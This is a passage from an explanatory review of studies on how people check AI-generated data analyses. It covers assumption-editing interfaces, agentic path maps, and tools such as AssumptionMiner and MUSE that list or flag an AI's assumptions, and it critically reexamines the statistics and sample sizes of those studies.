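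Participants completed a tutorial and a warm-up task on each interface, then had up to 15 minutes per task. When they believed the result was correct, they told the experimenter, who compared it with the expected answer. If a difficulty remained, the experimenter gave a hint about it, with a maximum of two hints per task. The number of hints therefore measures how often participants stopped checking too early.

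Participants knew their job was to find and correct the AI's mistakes, and the experimenter explained each dataset and its relevant columns before they began. These conditions favour careful checking. Because the AI's unaided answer was always wrong, the study could not measure how often people mistake a correct answer for a wrong one.

### Easier to check, with faults left in

After doing two tasks on an interface, participants answered questions about it, including how easy it was to verify the AI's responses and how much control they felt they had over the analysis. They rated both new interfaces significantly higher than the baseline on those two questions.

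| | Chat baseline | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of verification | Reference | Higher (p = 0.016) | Higher (p = 0.016) |
| Feeling of control | Reference | Higher (p = 0.004) | Higher (p = 0.001) |
| Hints needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Hints per 100 episodes | 36 | 28 | 22 |
| Tasks not completed | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean completion time | 543 seconds | 658 seconds | 588 seconds |

In 31 of the 108 episodes, participants declared a task finished while a fault remained. Neither the number of hints (p = 0.606) nor completion time differed significantly between the interfaces. The team considers the times rough because participants had to think aloud while they worked.

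That 31 is high for experienced programmers who knew they were looking for mistakes. People who cannot read the code, or who have no reason to expect an error, would probably miss more. Stronger models would avoid some of these faults, such as the inconsistent capital letters, but they could not work out from programming skill alone whether this user wants sub-brands included.

The ratings for ease of verification only just met the team's significance threshold of 0.016, which it had lowered from 0.05 to allow for three pairwise comparisons. Participants did not feel significantly more successful at getting accurate results with the new interfaces, or find it significantly easier to steer the AI to the solution they wanted. The lead author ran every session, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that participants may favour a system they think the researcher cares about, although the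 researcher did not claim the prototypes as their own. Many participants were also frustrated that they could not edit the baseline's code, so part of the greater control they felt with the new interfaces may be unrelated to assumptions.

The hint counts favour Stepwise, but the unfinished tasks count against it. The paper describes recording hints for tasks that participants eventually completed, which would exclude the seven they did not. If each hint belongs to a separate episode, adding those seven gives 14 episodes of difficulty for the baseline and 12 for each of the new interfaces, almost no difference. However, participants who ran out of time may have noticed a fault without being able to fix it, and one person accounted for three of the seven unfinished tasks. Even so, Stepwise's apparent advantage depends partly on which failures one counts.

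### What 36 episodes can detect

The interfaces may have affected hints, since a p-value of 0.606 does not show that there was no effect. If each hint is counted as one episode with a missed fault, participants stopped too early in about 36% of episodes with the baseline, 28% with Phasewise and 22% with Stepwise. If the gap between 36% and 22% is real, Stepwise prevented more than a third of these failures, which would be a worthwhile improvement.

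The experiment was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives n, the number of independent episodes that each interface would need:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 13/36, p₂ is 8/36 and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the gap is real. The numerator is about 3.22 and the denominator about 0.0193, so n is about 167. At the stricter threshold of 0.016, n rises to roughly 225.

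With 36 episodes per interface, the experiment had only about a 25% chance of detecting a gap this large as statistically significant. For that chance to reach 80%, Stepwise would have had to cut the number of episodes with a missed fault from 13 to about 3. The 95% confidence interval for Stepwise's effect runs from about 7 percentage points worse than the baseline to about 35 points better.

These figures are approximate because the formula treats all episodes as independent. Each person contributed two episodes per interface, and someone who checks carefully in one is likely to check carefully in the other, so the 36 episodes contain less information than 36 from different people would. However, everyone used all three interfaces, which makes the comparison more precise by removing some of the variation between careful and careless people. Neither effect is likely to make 36 episodes equivalent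 to 167.

The difference in ratings could reach significance in the same small sample because participants' opinions differed more consistently between interfaces than their hints did. A study of this size can therefore establish that people feel better able to check the results, but not determine whether they actually check them better.

### Why it felt easier

Participants' comments suggest several reasons why easier checking might not have helped them catch many more errors, but the team did not test any of these reasons separately.

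With all three interfaces, people still verified results mainly by reading the code and opening the intermediate tables, as the analysts in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* had done. One participant said that "you still have to read all the code". The list of assumptions could not replace these checks, partly because GPT-4 Turbo's code sometimes appeared not to reflect an edited assumption. In the drama task, the list could show "Unknown" as excluded while the code kept it, which would leave a user who trusted the list worse off than one who had never seen it.

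Participants could also discover the AI's choices by asking about its code. Thirteen of the 18 used the side panel to have the AI explain part of its code. One asked about an unfamiliar function and learned that it replaced missing values with the word "Unknown", which the participant did not want.

Being able to edit assumptions changed how some people read them. One participant tended to accept the baseline's fixed assumptions without question but was more critical of those in the new interfaces. Several said that Stepwise made them think about each small piece of the analysis. Another felt less need to validate the result because they had been inspecting it after every step. Both reactions would make verification feel easier, but feeling less need to validate the result could leave more faults in the final answer, especially in how the steps fit together.

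Phasewise gave people more to read before any code appeared, and they felt significantly more overwhelmed by it than by the baseline (p = 0.008). Seven participants liked seeing each column's statistics and assumptions together. One immediately found the "Unknown" genre there and changed the assumption to handle it. Others complained about the amount on screen, and one found some of the assumptions irrelevant to the task. Phasewise grouped assumptions by column, so an assumption that didn't affect the answer could take up as much space as one that did.

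Changing an assumption also became more disruptive as the work went on. The system regenerates everything after an edited assumption, so if a user corrects the code for ranking the dramas and then goes back to exclude "Unknown", the correction disappears from the current version. One participant discovered this by losing an edit. Others avoided changing early assumptions once they had made later changes, and one worried about having to reread everything after each small edit. They wanted the system to mark the parts that a change had made out of date and leave the rest alone.

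Several participants preferred to see a result before editing anything. One said they "just want to see the result first and then trim it". Some preferred this because the assumptions and the plan did not always show how the AI would calculate something, and running the code was the quickest way to find out. Five participants at least sometimes preferred to steer the AI with ordinary messages. One of them said they knew exactly how a prompt would affect the output but could not tell what editing an assumption in Phasewise would do.

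Both new interfaces invited people to edit assumptions before there was a result to compare, which limits how far the experiment tested varying them. In the customer survey example, a manager who reads "blank ratings: ignored" before seeing any average cannot tell how much that choice matters. Participants could go back and compare versions in the tabs, but only by regenerating the later steps.

Participants had one quick way to test an assumption, which was to look at the data by running a separate query. This was the most popular feature of the side panel, with 82 uses, compared with 26 for questions about code and 17 for generating new code. Every participant used it at least once, and about three-quarters of the queries were attempts to understand the data and its limitations. One person plotted a column's distribution to choose a cut-off for outliers, which a written assumption alone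 would not have supplied.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues concluded that Stepwise was the most balanced and effective of the three interfaces, a conclusion based more on the ratings and interviews than on the hints. They noted that future work should measure actual control, since participants had reported only how much control they felt. For design, they mainly suggested letting the AI attempt the whole task first and then giving users many places to check and change its work. In the drama task, for example, the user would get a list of 20 titles, exclude "Unknown", and see which titles dropped out.

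## Showing the analyses an agent did not choose: the Agentic Path Maps experiment

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues look for a way to prevent mistakes like the one in the teacher's aquarium booking. The school ended up owing a surcharge because the price was correct only for state residents. The teacher had given the children's ages, expecting younger visitors to pay less, but had not thought to say where they lived.

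An agent could avoid the surcharge by stopping to ask where the children live. But a long task contains many such choices, and people who delegate rarely want to answer a question about each one. The agent could guess from a stored profile of the teacher, but this raises privacy concerns, and no profile contains everything. It could also list its assumptions, as the document-search system Criticality does, but the teacher would still have to work out the other price.

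With a path map, the agent finishes the task without interruption, and the interface then shows other routes the agent could have taken and the result of each. The teacher would see the resident and non-resident prices side by side before paying. Seeing the result first would also suit the participants in the Toronto and Microsoft experiment who wanted to see a result before they edited any assumptions.

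### Eight design decisions

To work out what a path map could contain, the researchers searched for papers on ten related topics, including multiverse analysis, decision trees and debugging tools for AI agents. They found 2,402 papers and narrowed them to 56 that describe a visual tool for comparing several options. From these they derived eight decisions a designer has to make.

| Design decision | Main options | Choice in the experiment |
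|---|---|---|
| Objective | Understanding, fitting the user's needs, better performance, creativity | Understanding |
| Structure | Choices that affect later ones, independent choices, outcomes alone | Choices that affect one another |
| Who acts | The agent, the user or both | The researchers prepared everything |
| Timing | All at once, step by step, in repeated rounds, on demand | All at once |
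| Quantity | Every option, a sample, the current step, choices without outcomes | One, three or nine analyses |
| Explanations | Reasons for choices, a recommended option, highlighted differences, the influence of each choice | Reasons for choices and their influence |
| Visual form | A loose collection, or a diagram linking choices to outcomes | A grid linking choices to outcomes |
| Interactions | Opening details, filtering, grouping, editing, asking for more | Opening details |

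The experiment varied only the number of alternatives, because the researchers expected extra alternatives to require more computing and mental effort. Participants could open an explanation of any choice, but they could not switch a choice on or off or ask for an analysis that was not already on the screen. Four participants asked for a way to switch individual choices, and two wanted to filter the analyses.

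### The two interfaces

The experiment used data analysis instead of ticket prices because an analysis produces a number that researchers can compare with people's beliefs. The alternative analyses came from *BLADE*, a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, for AI. To create it, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 trained analysts and had several work independently on each research question. The analysts then judged whether each other's choices were justifiable and met to settle their disagreements.

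Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues picked two questions from the benchmark on which defensible analyses gave results ranging from negative to positive. One was whether having children reduces extramarital affairs. The other was how the relative size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a contest with another group. Human experts had devised nine analyses of each question, though participants learned this only at the end. An AI agent called DataVoyager carried out the analyses, the researchers checked its code by hand, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the explanations.

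The baseline interface showed one analysis, with the question and result at the top, then the choices behind the result, such as the statistical method, and the code at the bottom. Clicking a choice opened a short description and a reason for it. The baseline therefore already displayed assumptions, and more fully than most chatbots do, but it did not show the alternatives.

The path map ordered several results from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath. Each column stood for one analysis and each row for one option, such as including gender as a control variable. A filled box meant that the analysis used that option. Clicking a box, row or column opened the same kind of description as in the baseline, and clicking the name of a decision opened a note on the trade-offs between its options. Selecting a column showed its code.

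A reader can use such a grid to see how one choice affects the result only by comparing two columns that differ only in that choice. Analyses by independent experts often differ in several ways at once, so the reader may see that two results conflict but not know which choice is responsible. A switch for each choice would solve this if the system could run the missing combinations.

### Measuring a change of belief

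The researchers recruited 48 people, mainly through their university, who knew some statistics but not enough to build a multiverse analysis themselves. Each person spent an hour on a video call and received $50. Everyone used both interfaces, with a different question for each. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and which question was paired with each.

Before seeing any results, participants marked on a scale the relationship they thought most likely, then used a slider to show the range of alternatives they considered plausible. They could read the analysis or analyses for as long as they wanted, but were encouraged to move on after ten minutes. They then marked their belief again without being able to look back at the results.

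The baseline always showed either the lowest or the highest of the nine results. For half the participants, this result pointed in the same direction as their initial belief, and for the other half, in the opposite direction. With the path map, half the participants saw all nine analyses and half saw only the three with the lowest, median and highest results.

The main measure was the weight of advice, which psychologists have long used to study how people respond to each other's estimates:

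weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (displayed value − initial estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses that having children raises the rate of affairs by 2 percentage points. The displayed analysis puts the increase at 10 points, and the participant's final estimate is 8. The weight is (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.75, so the participant moved three-quarters of the way to the displayed value. A mean weight of 0.5 across participants could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half adopted the displayed value and half kept their first guess.

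Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues acknowledge that a multiverse has no single correct answer. They still counted a large shift away from the median towards an extreme result as misleading, and measured overreliance by how much weight people gave to extreme results.

### Smaller shifts towards extreme results

The researchers registered seven hypotheses in advance, each predicting how the path map would differ from the single analysis. They estimated the differences with a Bayesian model, which gives the probability that an effect lies in the predicted direction. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, with the range of plausible values in brackets.

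| Prediction for the path map | Effect size | Average difference | Probability of predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower weight on an extreme result | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) | −0.28 | 99.9% |
| Final belief closer to the median | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) | −0.95 on a standardised scale | 96.5% |
| Wider range of plausible values | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) | 2% of the slider's range | 73.9% |
| More time reading | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) | 138 seconds | Almost 100% |
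| Task feels more complex | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 0.67 points out of 9 | 99.4% |
| Presentation feels more demanding | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) | 0.41 points out of 9 | 95.2% |
| More effort goes into learning | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) | 0.18 points out of 9 | 82.4% |

People gave less weight to extreme results with the path map, and this was the clearest change in belief. The fall of 0.28 is substantial. Someone who would otherwise have moved three-quarters of the way towards a single extreme result would move a little less than halfway. The shift towards the median is less certain because its plausible range reaches zero.

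The paper calls the first of these effects (−0.63) very large and the second (−0.38) large, using thresholds that count anything above 0.4 in magnitude as very large. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues used cut-offs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for small, medium and large effects in their earlier study of web-browsing agents. Those cut-offs would make the first effect medium and the second small.

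People hardly became less certain. Those with the path map saw that the results of competent analyses of the same data differed even in the direction of the relationship, yet the range of values they considered plausible was, on average, wider by only about 2% of the slider. In interviews, seven participants said they had widened their uncertainty in response to the conflicting results. A manager who moves her estimate to a safer figure but remains just as sure of it may still make a decision that the data cannot support.

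Five other participants settled on the median, four looked for the one correct analysis, and one of those four also chose the analysis that best matched their own beliefs. Two worried about p-hacking. They all had the same kind of display, which suggests that people don't learn how to use a grid of alternatives just by being shown one.

People spent about 103 to 173 seconds longer reading on average, so they did more than glance at the additional results, but the extra time is weak evidence that they evaluated those results well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably.

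About two-thirds of participants preferred the path map even though it took more effort. Five said it gave them a greater sense of agency. One felt they had done more of the work themselves instead of accepting the AI's way as the only one. Another wanted the AI to recommend one of the analyses while keeping the rest visible in case they disagreed.

### Three analyses or nine

Showing nine analyses instead of three produced slight estimated improvements, with effects of −0.20 on the weight of extreme results and −0.24 on the distance from the median. Participants who saw nine spent about 26 seconds longer and found the task somewhat more complex, but reported putting slightly less effort into learning. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues conclude that additional alternatives bring diminishing returns and that a small sample is a promising compromise.

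The data are too sparse to support a firm conclusion about this. The plausible range for the effect on weight runs from −0.74 to 0.34, and for the distance from the median from −0.80 to 0.34. Nine analyses could therefore be much better than three or moderately worse. The difference in reading time could be anything from 64 seconds less to 115 seconds more. The comparison was between two groups of 24 people, whereas the main experiment compared each person with themselves. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 between separate groups would require about 390 people in each.

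The three analyses were also an unusually informative sample. Of the 84 ways to choose three analyses from nine, only one gives the lowest, median and highest results. A system has to run the full set to identify those three, so showing only them saves reading time but no computing. An agent that ran just three analyses might miss the extremes, and the experiment did not test how people would interpret such a sample.

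The same limits apply to the comparison between baseline results that agreed with a participant's first belief and those that disagreed. Participants gave less weight to a result that disagreed (−0.22, plausible range −0.75 to 0.31) and reported putting less effort into learning from it. If a larger study confirmed this, alternatives would matter most when the agent's answer matches what the user expected, because the user then has the least reason to doubt it.

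### Alternatives that people did not think of

After each task, the researchers asked participants what they would try next. Only six of the 48 named a specific alternative, four of them a control variable and two a statistical model. Ten others wanted to change the variables or the model but didn't say how. One of these ten wanted to try different approaches but was "not sure what exactly those would entail".

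This supports showing people alternatives. People using the baseline saw the agent's choices, the reasons for them and the code, but rarely thought of a concrete alternative.

The result probably exaggerates the problem for experts, since the researchers deliberately recruited people who could not have built a multiverse themselves. The question may also have missed alternatives that participants had thought of but did not want to try next, such as leaving out a control variable. A more direct test would be to ask participants to name any choice they thought another competent analyst might have made differently.

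Experts may also be needed to screen out bad alternatives. The alternatives in this experiment had already passed a review by human analysts, but an agent in ordinary use would have to generate its own. When Gu and colleagues built the benchmark in 2024, their experts agreed on 75% of the data-processing choices that other experts had made, but on only 27% of those suggested by GPT-4. Current models are much stronger, so that gap may have narrowed. Someone or something still has to reject the bad options, because a grid gives an indefensible analysis the same space as a sound one. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues expect this to complicate future studies of maps that agents make themselves.

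### The missing median

The experiment measured changes in belief and did not ask participants to find errors. Every analysis shown was defensible, so a participant who moved towards a single extreme result had not overlooked a mistake. It is reasonable for someone who knows little about capuchin monkeys to move most of the way towards a competent analysis. The display misled these participants by leaving out the other eight analyses. The result fits the paper's claim that a valid output can mislead, but it does not show that path maps help people reject wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues did measure whether people could reject wrong answers, and their display of requirements and assumptions raised overall accuracy only from 73% to 77%.

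The choice of baseline also makes it hard to tell why beliefs changed. The single analysis was always the lowest or highest of the nine, while the path map always included the median. People influenced by what they see will tend to finish nearer the median when it is on the screen. A third group that saw only the median analysis would separate the effect of seeing alternatives from the effect of seeing a typical number. Anyone in that group who adopted the AI's result would finish on the median without having considered any alternative.

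Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues used extreme results to isolate the tendency to anchor on one valid result and establish whether the effect exists. That makes sense for a first experiment, but the size of the effect they measured applies to an unfavourable case. An agent equally likely to return any of the nine analyses would return the lowest or highest result only 22% of the time. In most of the other cases, seeing the alternatives would change the reader's belief less. However, an agent that searches through many analyses for a striking result would return extremes more often.

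### How the formula treats the two displays

Calculating the weight of advice requires one displayed value, but the path map showed nine results. The researchers used the value that the participant had moved towards. They justify this by analogy with Bayesian reasoning, in which people update towards the evidence.

This changes what the weight means. Suppose the path map shows results of −6, 4 and 10, and the participant from the earlier example, who began at 2, adopts the median of 4. They moved up towards 10, so their weight is (4 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.25. With the baseline, a participant who adopted the single result of 10 would have a weight of 1. Both accepted a number from the screen without question. The lower weight shows that the participant with the path map was less drawn to an extreme, but not that they relied less on the AI. Some participants probably did accept the median in this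 way, since five described settling on it.

The definition also has an effect in the opposite direction. If someone who sees only the result of 10 lowers their estimate from 2 to 0, their weight is −0.25 because they moved away from the displayed value. With the path map, the same change counts as moving towards −6 and gives a weight of +0.25. Negative weights can therefore lower the baseline's average but hardly ever occur with the path map, which would make the path map look worse than it is.

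The researchers then removed all weights below −0.5 or above 1.5, which was not in their registered plan. They explain that the weights in their pilot study fell between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts for rational behaviour, but that the main study produced large outliers. They also report that some participants were confused and entered unlikely beliefs.

Extreme weights can also arise without confusion, because the formula is unstable when the first estimate is close to the displayed value. Someone who begins at 9, sees 10 and ends at 7 has a weight of (7 − 9) ÷ (10 − 9) = −2, although they changed their estimate by only two points. Some exclusion rule was probably necessary, but almost all the values removed by the lower cut-off come from the baseline. Removing them raises the baseline's average and widens the gap in favour of the path map. Comparing median weights instead of means, with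 every participant included, would show how much the result depends on the cut-offs.

The distance between the final belief and the median does not use this formula, so neither the changing definition nor the exclusions affect it. The effect on this distance is in the same direction as the effect on the weight of advice, but smaller and less certain.

### When the extreme result is the right one

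On both measures of belief, the median is the safest final answer. Rohrer and colleagues argue that a multiverse fails as a tool for inference when its analyses estimate different quantities. In the question about affairs, an analysis that holds marital satisfaction constant would leave out any effect children have by straining the marriage, while one that ignores satisfaction would include it. The midpoint between those results would not estimate either quantity.

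The median can also be wrong for a particular user even when all the analyses address the same question. In the customer survey example, the four possible averages are 2.6, 3.0, 3.25 and 4.0, with a median of 3.125. Suppose the manager initially expects 3.5, then sees all four averages, remembers that her company counts blanks as zero, and settles on 2.6. She has used the display as its designers intended. Yet her weight of advice on an extreme result is 1, the score for complete overreliance, and her answer is further from the median than the AI's original figure of 3.25.

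The teacher at the aquarium had private information that made one analysis right for her, so a price halfway between the two rates would have been no use. Participants in the experiment could not have been in her position, because they had confirmed beforehand that they did not know the datasets and had no such information.

An experiment closer to the teacher's problem would give each participant a private fact, such as where the children live, and ask them to accept or reject the agent's price. The agent's assumption would fit the fact for half of the participants and conflict with it for the rest, so the experiment would measure both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. This design would follow the researchers' argument that evaluations should treat correctness as particular to each user. Comparing a single price, a list of assumptions and a path map would show whether people need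 to see the alternative results or only a reminder that residency matters.

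## Systems that turn an AI's assumptions into a list

A system has to find the assumptions behind an AI output before it can show them. Four designs published in 2026 use language models to find them. Their lists can omit an assumption that matters or include one that the output does not follow.

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, counts an unrequested choice in AI-written code as an assumption only if an alternative would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently on some input. A complete list contains every such assumption, and a faithful list contains only assumptions the code follows.

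### Four ways to produce a list

AssumptionMiner identifies assumptions in code that a model has already written. For example, a developer might ask for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token, and a model might write it in under a dozen lines. AssumptionMiner then gives the model both the request and the code, and prompts it to list every design decision the request did not require, with a realistic alternative to each. The list for this example has five entries, including the use of MD5, which is no longer secure, to protect stored passwords.

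Each entry appears as a card coloured by severity, and hovering over it highlights the lines of code it affects. If the developer changes MD5 to bcrypt, a stronger method, the system rewrites only those lines. Wu sorted assumptions into six categories and counted how many of 180 short Python tasks contained each.

| Category | Example | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | The caller will never supply an empty list | 86% |
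| Error policy | A failed search returns an empty list instead of an error | 81% |
| Performance | The code uses extra memory to run faster | 76% |
| Data format | The answer gives the positions of two numbers, not the numbers themselves | 75% |
| Persistence | Login sessions exist only in memory | 4% |
| Security | The code protects passwords with MD5 | 3% |

The 180 tasks contained 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 each, although the code averaged only 11 lines. Assumptions about security and persistence were rare, partly because 150 of the tasks came from standard programming tests, which contained neither kind.

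Criticality lists a model's assumptions before the model gives an answer. Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) designed it for people who make decisions from long documents. They note that the reasoning a model prints does not faithfully represent how it reached its answer. The system has the model build a new chain of reasoning in a fixed order, starting with the user's goal and the key questions, then the assumptions, and later a table comparing the options. The user can edit each part before the model writes the next.

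For each assumption, Criticality retrieves passages from the user's document and grades them on a five-level scale, from explicit support through neutral to explicit contradiction. It switches off any assumption that the document contradicts or barely supports, and uses only the remaining ones in later steps. In the paper's example, a student named Marcus uses a 290-page report on the future of jobs to help him choose a career. Criticality switches off an assumption about how quickly people can master technical skills, because a chart in the report weakly contradicts it. Marcus switches it back on because he thinks it should reflect his own situation.

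Comparing assumptions with a document can remove one that is right for the user, as Marcus's case shows. A survey file probably would not contain the rule that the manager's company has about blanks, so "count blanks as zero" could start switched off because nothing in the file supports it.

*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a second AI agent to monitor the one that analyses the data. It divides the first agent's log into stages, such as data cleaning, and describes each stage at five levels of detail, from a title down to the raw code. It also checks each stage for 20 kinds of suspicious behaviour and attaches a warning when it finds one. MUSE picks out choices that look questionable, whereas AssumptionMiner tries to list every assumption.

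In the paper's example, a sales manager who is forecasting demand sees a warning that the agent deleted every row with a missing value. The deletion may remove the early part of each product's sales history. The manager reads the explanation and chooses "Keep rows with partial history" from three suggested fixes. MUSE then sends the agent an instruction to redo that stage.

Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, divide the work among several small language models. They tested the design on particle physics, where a researcher writes a task card listing which collisions to keep and what to plot. One model writes the code. A second, the tracer, describes how the code carries out each item on the card. A third, the critique, compares that description with the card and reports mismatches. Another module, the Golden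 Axe Oracle, reads the card before any code exists and asks the researcher about ambiguous phrases.

### Tests with users

Chang and colleagues compared Criticality with ChatGPT 5 Pro, a reasoning model in an ordinary chat interface. Thirteen participants made two decisions based on documents, one with each system, and wrote a rationale for each decision. Raters who did not know which system a participant had used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better.

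Blind ratings are better evidence than participants' opinions of their own work. But a well-argued rationale can rest on an assumption that is wrong for the user, so higher ratings don't show that participants caught more wrong assumptions. Criticality also includes evidence links, feedback on the reasoning and a table of options, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list of assumptions.

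The MUSE study had 15 participants, five for each of three interfaces. One group saw the agent's raw logs. Another used DiLLS, an earlier interface with layered summaries, to which the researchers added warnings like those in MUSE. The third group used MUSE, which also let them ask about a step, verify a result or revise the work from inside the interface. Participants had up to 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting food delivery times. A task counted as a success if the program ran and the experimenters found no mistakes in how it prepared the data or built and tested the model.

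| | Raw logs | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Mean time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Warnings shown | None | 39 | 36 |
| Average number of warnings fixed | Not applicable | 0.8 | 2.8 |

MUSE was significantly faster than the raw logs (p = 0.035) but not significantly faster than DiLLS (p = 0.875). The difference in the number of successful tasks between MUSE and the raw logs could be due to chance (p = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test, which assumes the tasks are independent).

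Participants fixed over three times as many warnings with MUSE as with DiLLS (p = 0.012), but both groups succeeded at nine tasks out of ten, so MUSE had little room to do better. Many of the warnings may also have been unimportant. About 56% concerned code that used a column without first checking that it existed. Code that names a missing column usually crashes, so this warning rarely matters once the code has run.

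Participants made seven requests to revise validation methods, such as testing a model on a single split of the data, but only two about the meaning or structure of the data. Chen and colleagues suggest that people act on warnings with an obvious fix and ignore those that require knowledge of the subject. However, some of the ignored warnings may not have needed action, and the single-split warnings concerned something the agent was instructed to do.

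Confidence was highest with MUSE, and participants trusted its outputs more than those of DiLLS (p < 0.001), even though the success rates were equal. The study did not measure how many faults people noticed, so it cannot show whether participants placed that extra trust in results that deserved it. In the paper's example, a sales manager asks MUSE to verify a score of 0.9296 for how well the model's predictions fit past sales. MUSE recalculates the score and gets the same number, which reassures him. This check would catch a calculation error, but it would not show whether the agent had tested the model properly.

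### What the lists leave out

Wu measured completeness by comparing each extracted list with a reference list for the same code. Recall is the share of reference assumptions that the system found, and precision is the share of its entries that match the reference. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Among freely available models, combining the lists from two of them gave the best result, with a precision of 0.810, a recall of 0.823 and an F1 score of 0.816. This scoring is lenient because an entry only has to be in the same category as a reference assumption for that task. For example, "returns an empty list if no pair exists" would match "returns the first pair without looking for others", because both count as error policy.

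When an entry also had to name the same decision, the F1 score fell to 0.662. The system produced 689 entries and the reference had 676, so this score implies about 452 matches (0.662 × (689 + 676) ÷ 2), which means about a third of the reference assumptions were missing from the lists. That share is approximate because software determined whether two descriptions matched, and its results agreed with human judgement on only 24 of 30 sample pairs. The models tested are much weaker than current ones, which would probably miss fewer assumptions.

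The reference lists may be incomplete. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote them all, which also makes its own score of 0.806 on the stricter measure hard to interpret. Two developers reviewed the 111 entries for 30 of the tasks and removed two as invalid. They judged only the existing entries and did not add missing ones, so the true average could be higher than 3.8 per task.

Hammad and Nojiri found a case where the missing assumption changed the data substantially. One of their task cards called for a plot of the top quark's mass between 100 and 250 GeV (a unit of particle mass). In nine of ten runs, the code treated the plot's range as a rule for selecting data and discarded every collision outside it. Those runs kept 1,205 collisions, while the run without this rule kept 1,777, so the unrequested rule removed about a third of the data. Neither the tracer nor the critique revealed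 it.

A likely reason is that the tracer follows the items on the card, and the card had no item for this rule. Repeating the analysis would not have helped either, because a researcher who compared the ten runs would have seen 1,205 nine times and probably suspected the run that gave 1,777.

MUSE does not depend on the wording of the request in this way, but it detects only the problems its rules describe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that preset rules may miss some errors, and they did not measure how many errors went without a warning. One rule checks whether the agent inspected missing data. An agent could satisfy it by counting the blank survey ratings and then ignoring them, which would still be wrong for the manager. She would see no warning at that stage, just as if the agent had followed her company's rule.

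### Entries that the code does not follow

In one error Wu describes, AssumptionMiner listed "tokens expire after 1h" for code in which login tokens never expire. This could be worse than an omission, because a developer with no information about expiry might check the code, but one who read this entry would see no need to. Wu attributes such errors to language models' tendency to over-specify security when asked to audit code.

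Hammad and Nojiri audited the tracer's faithfulness in 50 runs covering 1,303 items, with human reviewers making the final judgement. They found 28 invented statements, 10 omissions and two other errors, so about 3% of items had a fault. But 15 of the 50 runs contained at least one fault, and that figure matters more to a researcher who reads a whole report.

The errors were also concentrated. In all ten runs of one analysis, the tracer described two combined objects that the code never defined. Running the same tracer again would have repeated the error, but a larger model given the same code did not make it.

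The 3% excludes the cut-offs for keeping or discarding collisions, which Hammad and Nojiri scored separately. The code applied 89 of the cut-offs they examined. The tracer fully described 49 of these, partly described 25, and named only the quantity, not the cut-off, for the other 15. It was therefore much less reliable on choices about which data to include, which readers would particularly want to see.

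Even an accurate entry helps only if someone recognises the problem. For three errors in the code, Hammad and Nojiri recorded whether the tracer's description revealed each one and whether the critique then caught it.

| Error in the code | Runs with the error | Revealed by the tracer | Caught by the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards collisions outside the plot's range | 9 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
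| Measures the distance to the leading jet of a certain type, not the closest | 8 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Calculates the wrong angle between two pairs of objects | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The tracer's description contained evidence of the second error every time, but the critique usually missed it. Hammad and Nojiri did not test whether physicists would have done better. Wu did not test AssumptionMiner with users either, and left whether it improves developers' decisions to future studies.

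There is therefore little direct evidence on whether a faulty list reassures people. The closest is the small study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, in which participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident when they had seen a list of requirements and assumptions. A stronger test would give people the same wrong output with an accurate list, a list that omits the decisive assumption, or no list.

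### When the user changes an entry

A list that was faithful at first may not be after an edit. AssumptionMiner's standard method linked only 56.9% of assumptions to approximately the right lines of code, and its best method, which uses an additional model call, linked 64.2%. If the link is wrong, the system rewrites the wrong lines.

Wu tested revisions by changing one assumption in each of the 180 tasks. AssumptionMiner altered less of the code than the other methods, but only 83.3% of its revised programs compiled, meaning the computer could read them as valid code. When a model edited the whole program at once, every revision compiled. Most failures happened because a change to one part broke another. In the login example, replacing MD5 can leave behind code written for the old method.

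Compiling is also a weak test, since a program can compile without implementing the new assumption. Wu left tests of the revised programs' behaviour to future work. The code that Stepwise and Phasewise generated did sometimes fail to reflect an edited assumption. Criticality should be less prone to this because it writes later steps from the assumptions the user has left on, but a model can still fail to follow the list it is given.

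### Short and long lists

A longer list is more likely to include the decisive assumption but takes more effort to read. Hammad and Nojiri compared two versions of their Oracle, running each 70 times. One listed every ambiguity it found, an average of 8.3 per run. The other could list at most three and was instructed to omit anything the card already settled.

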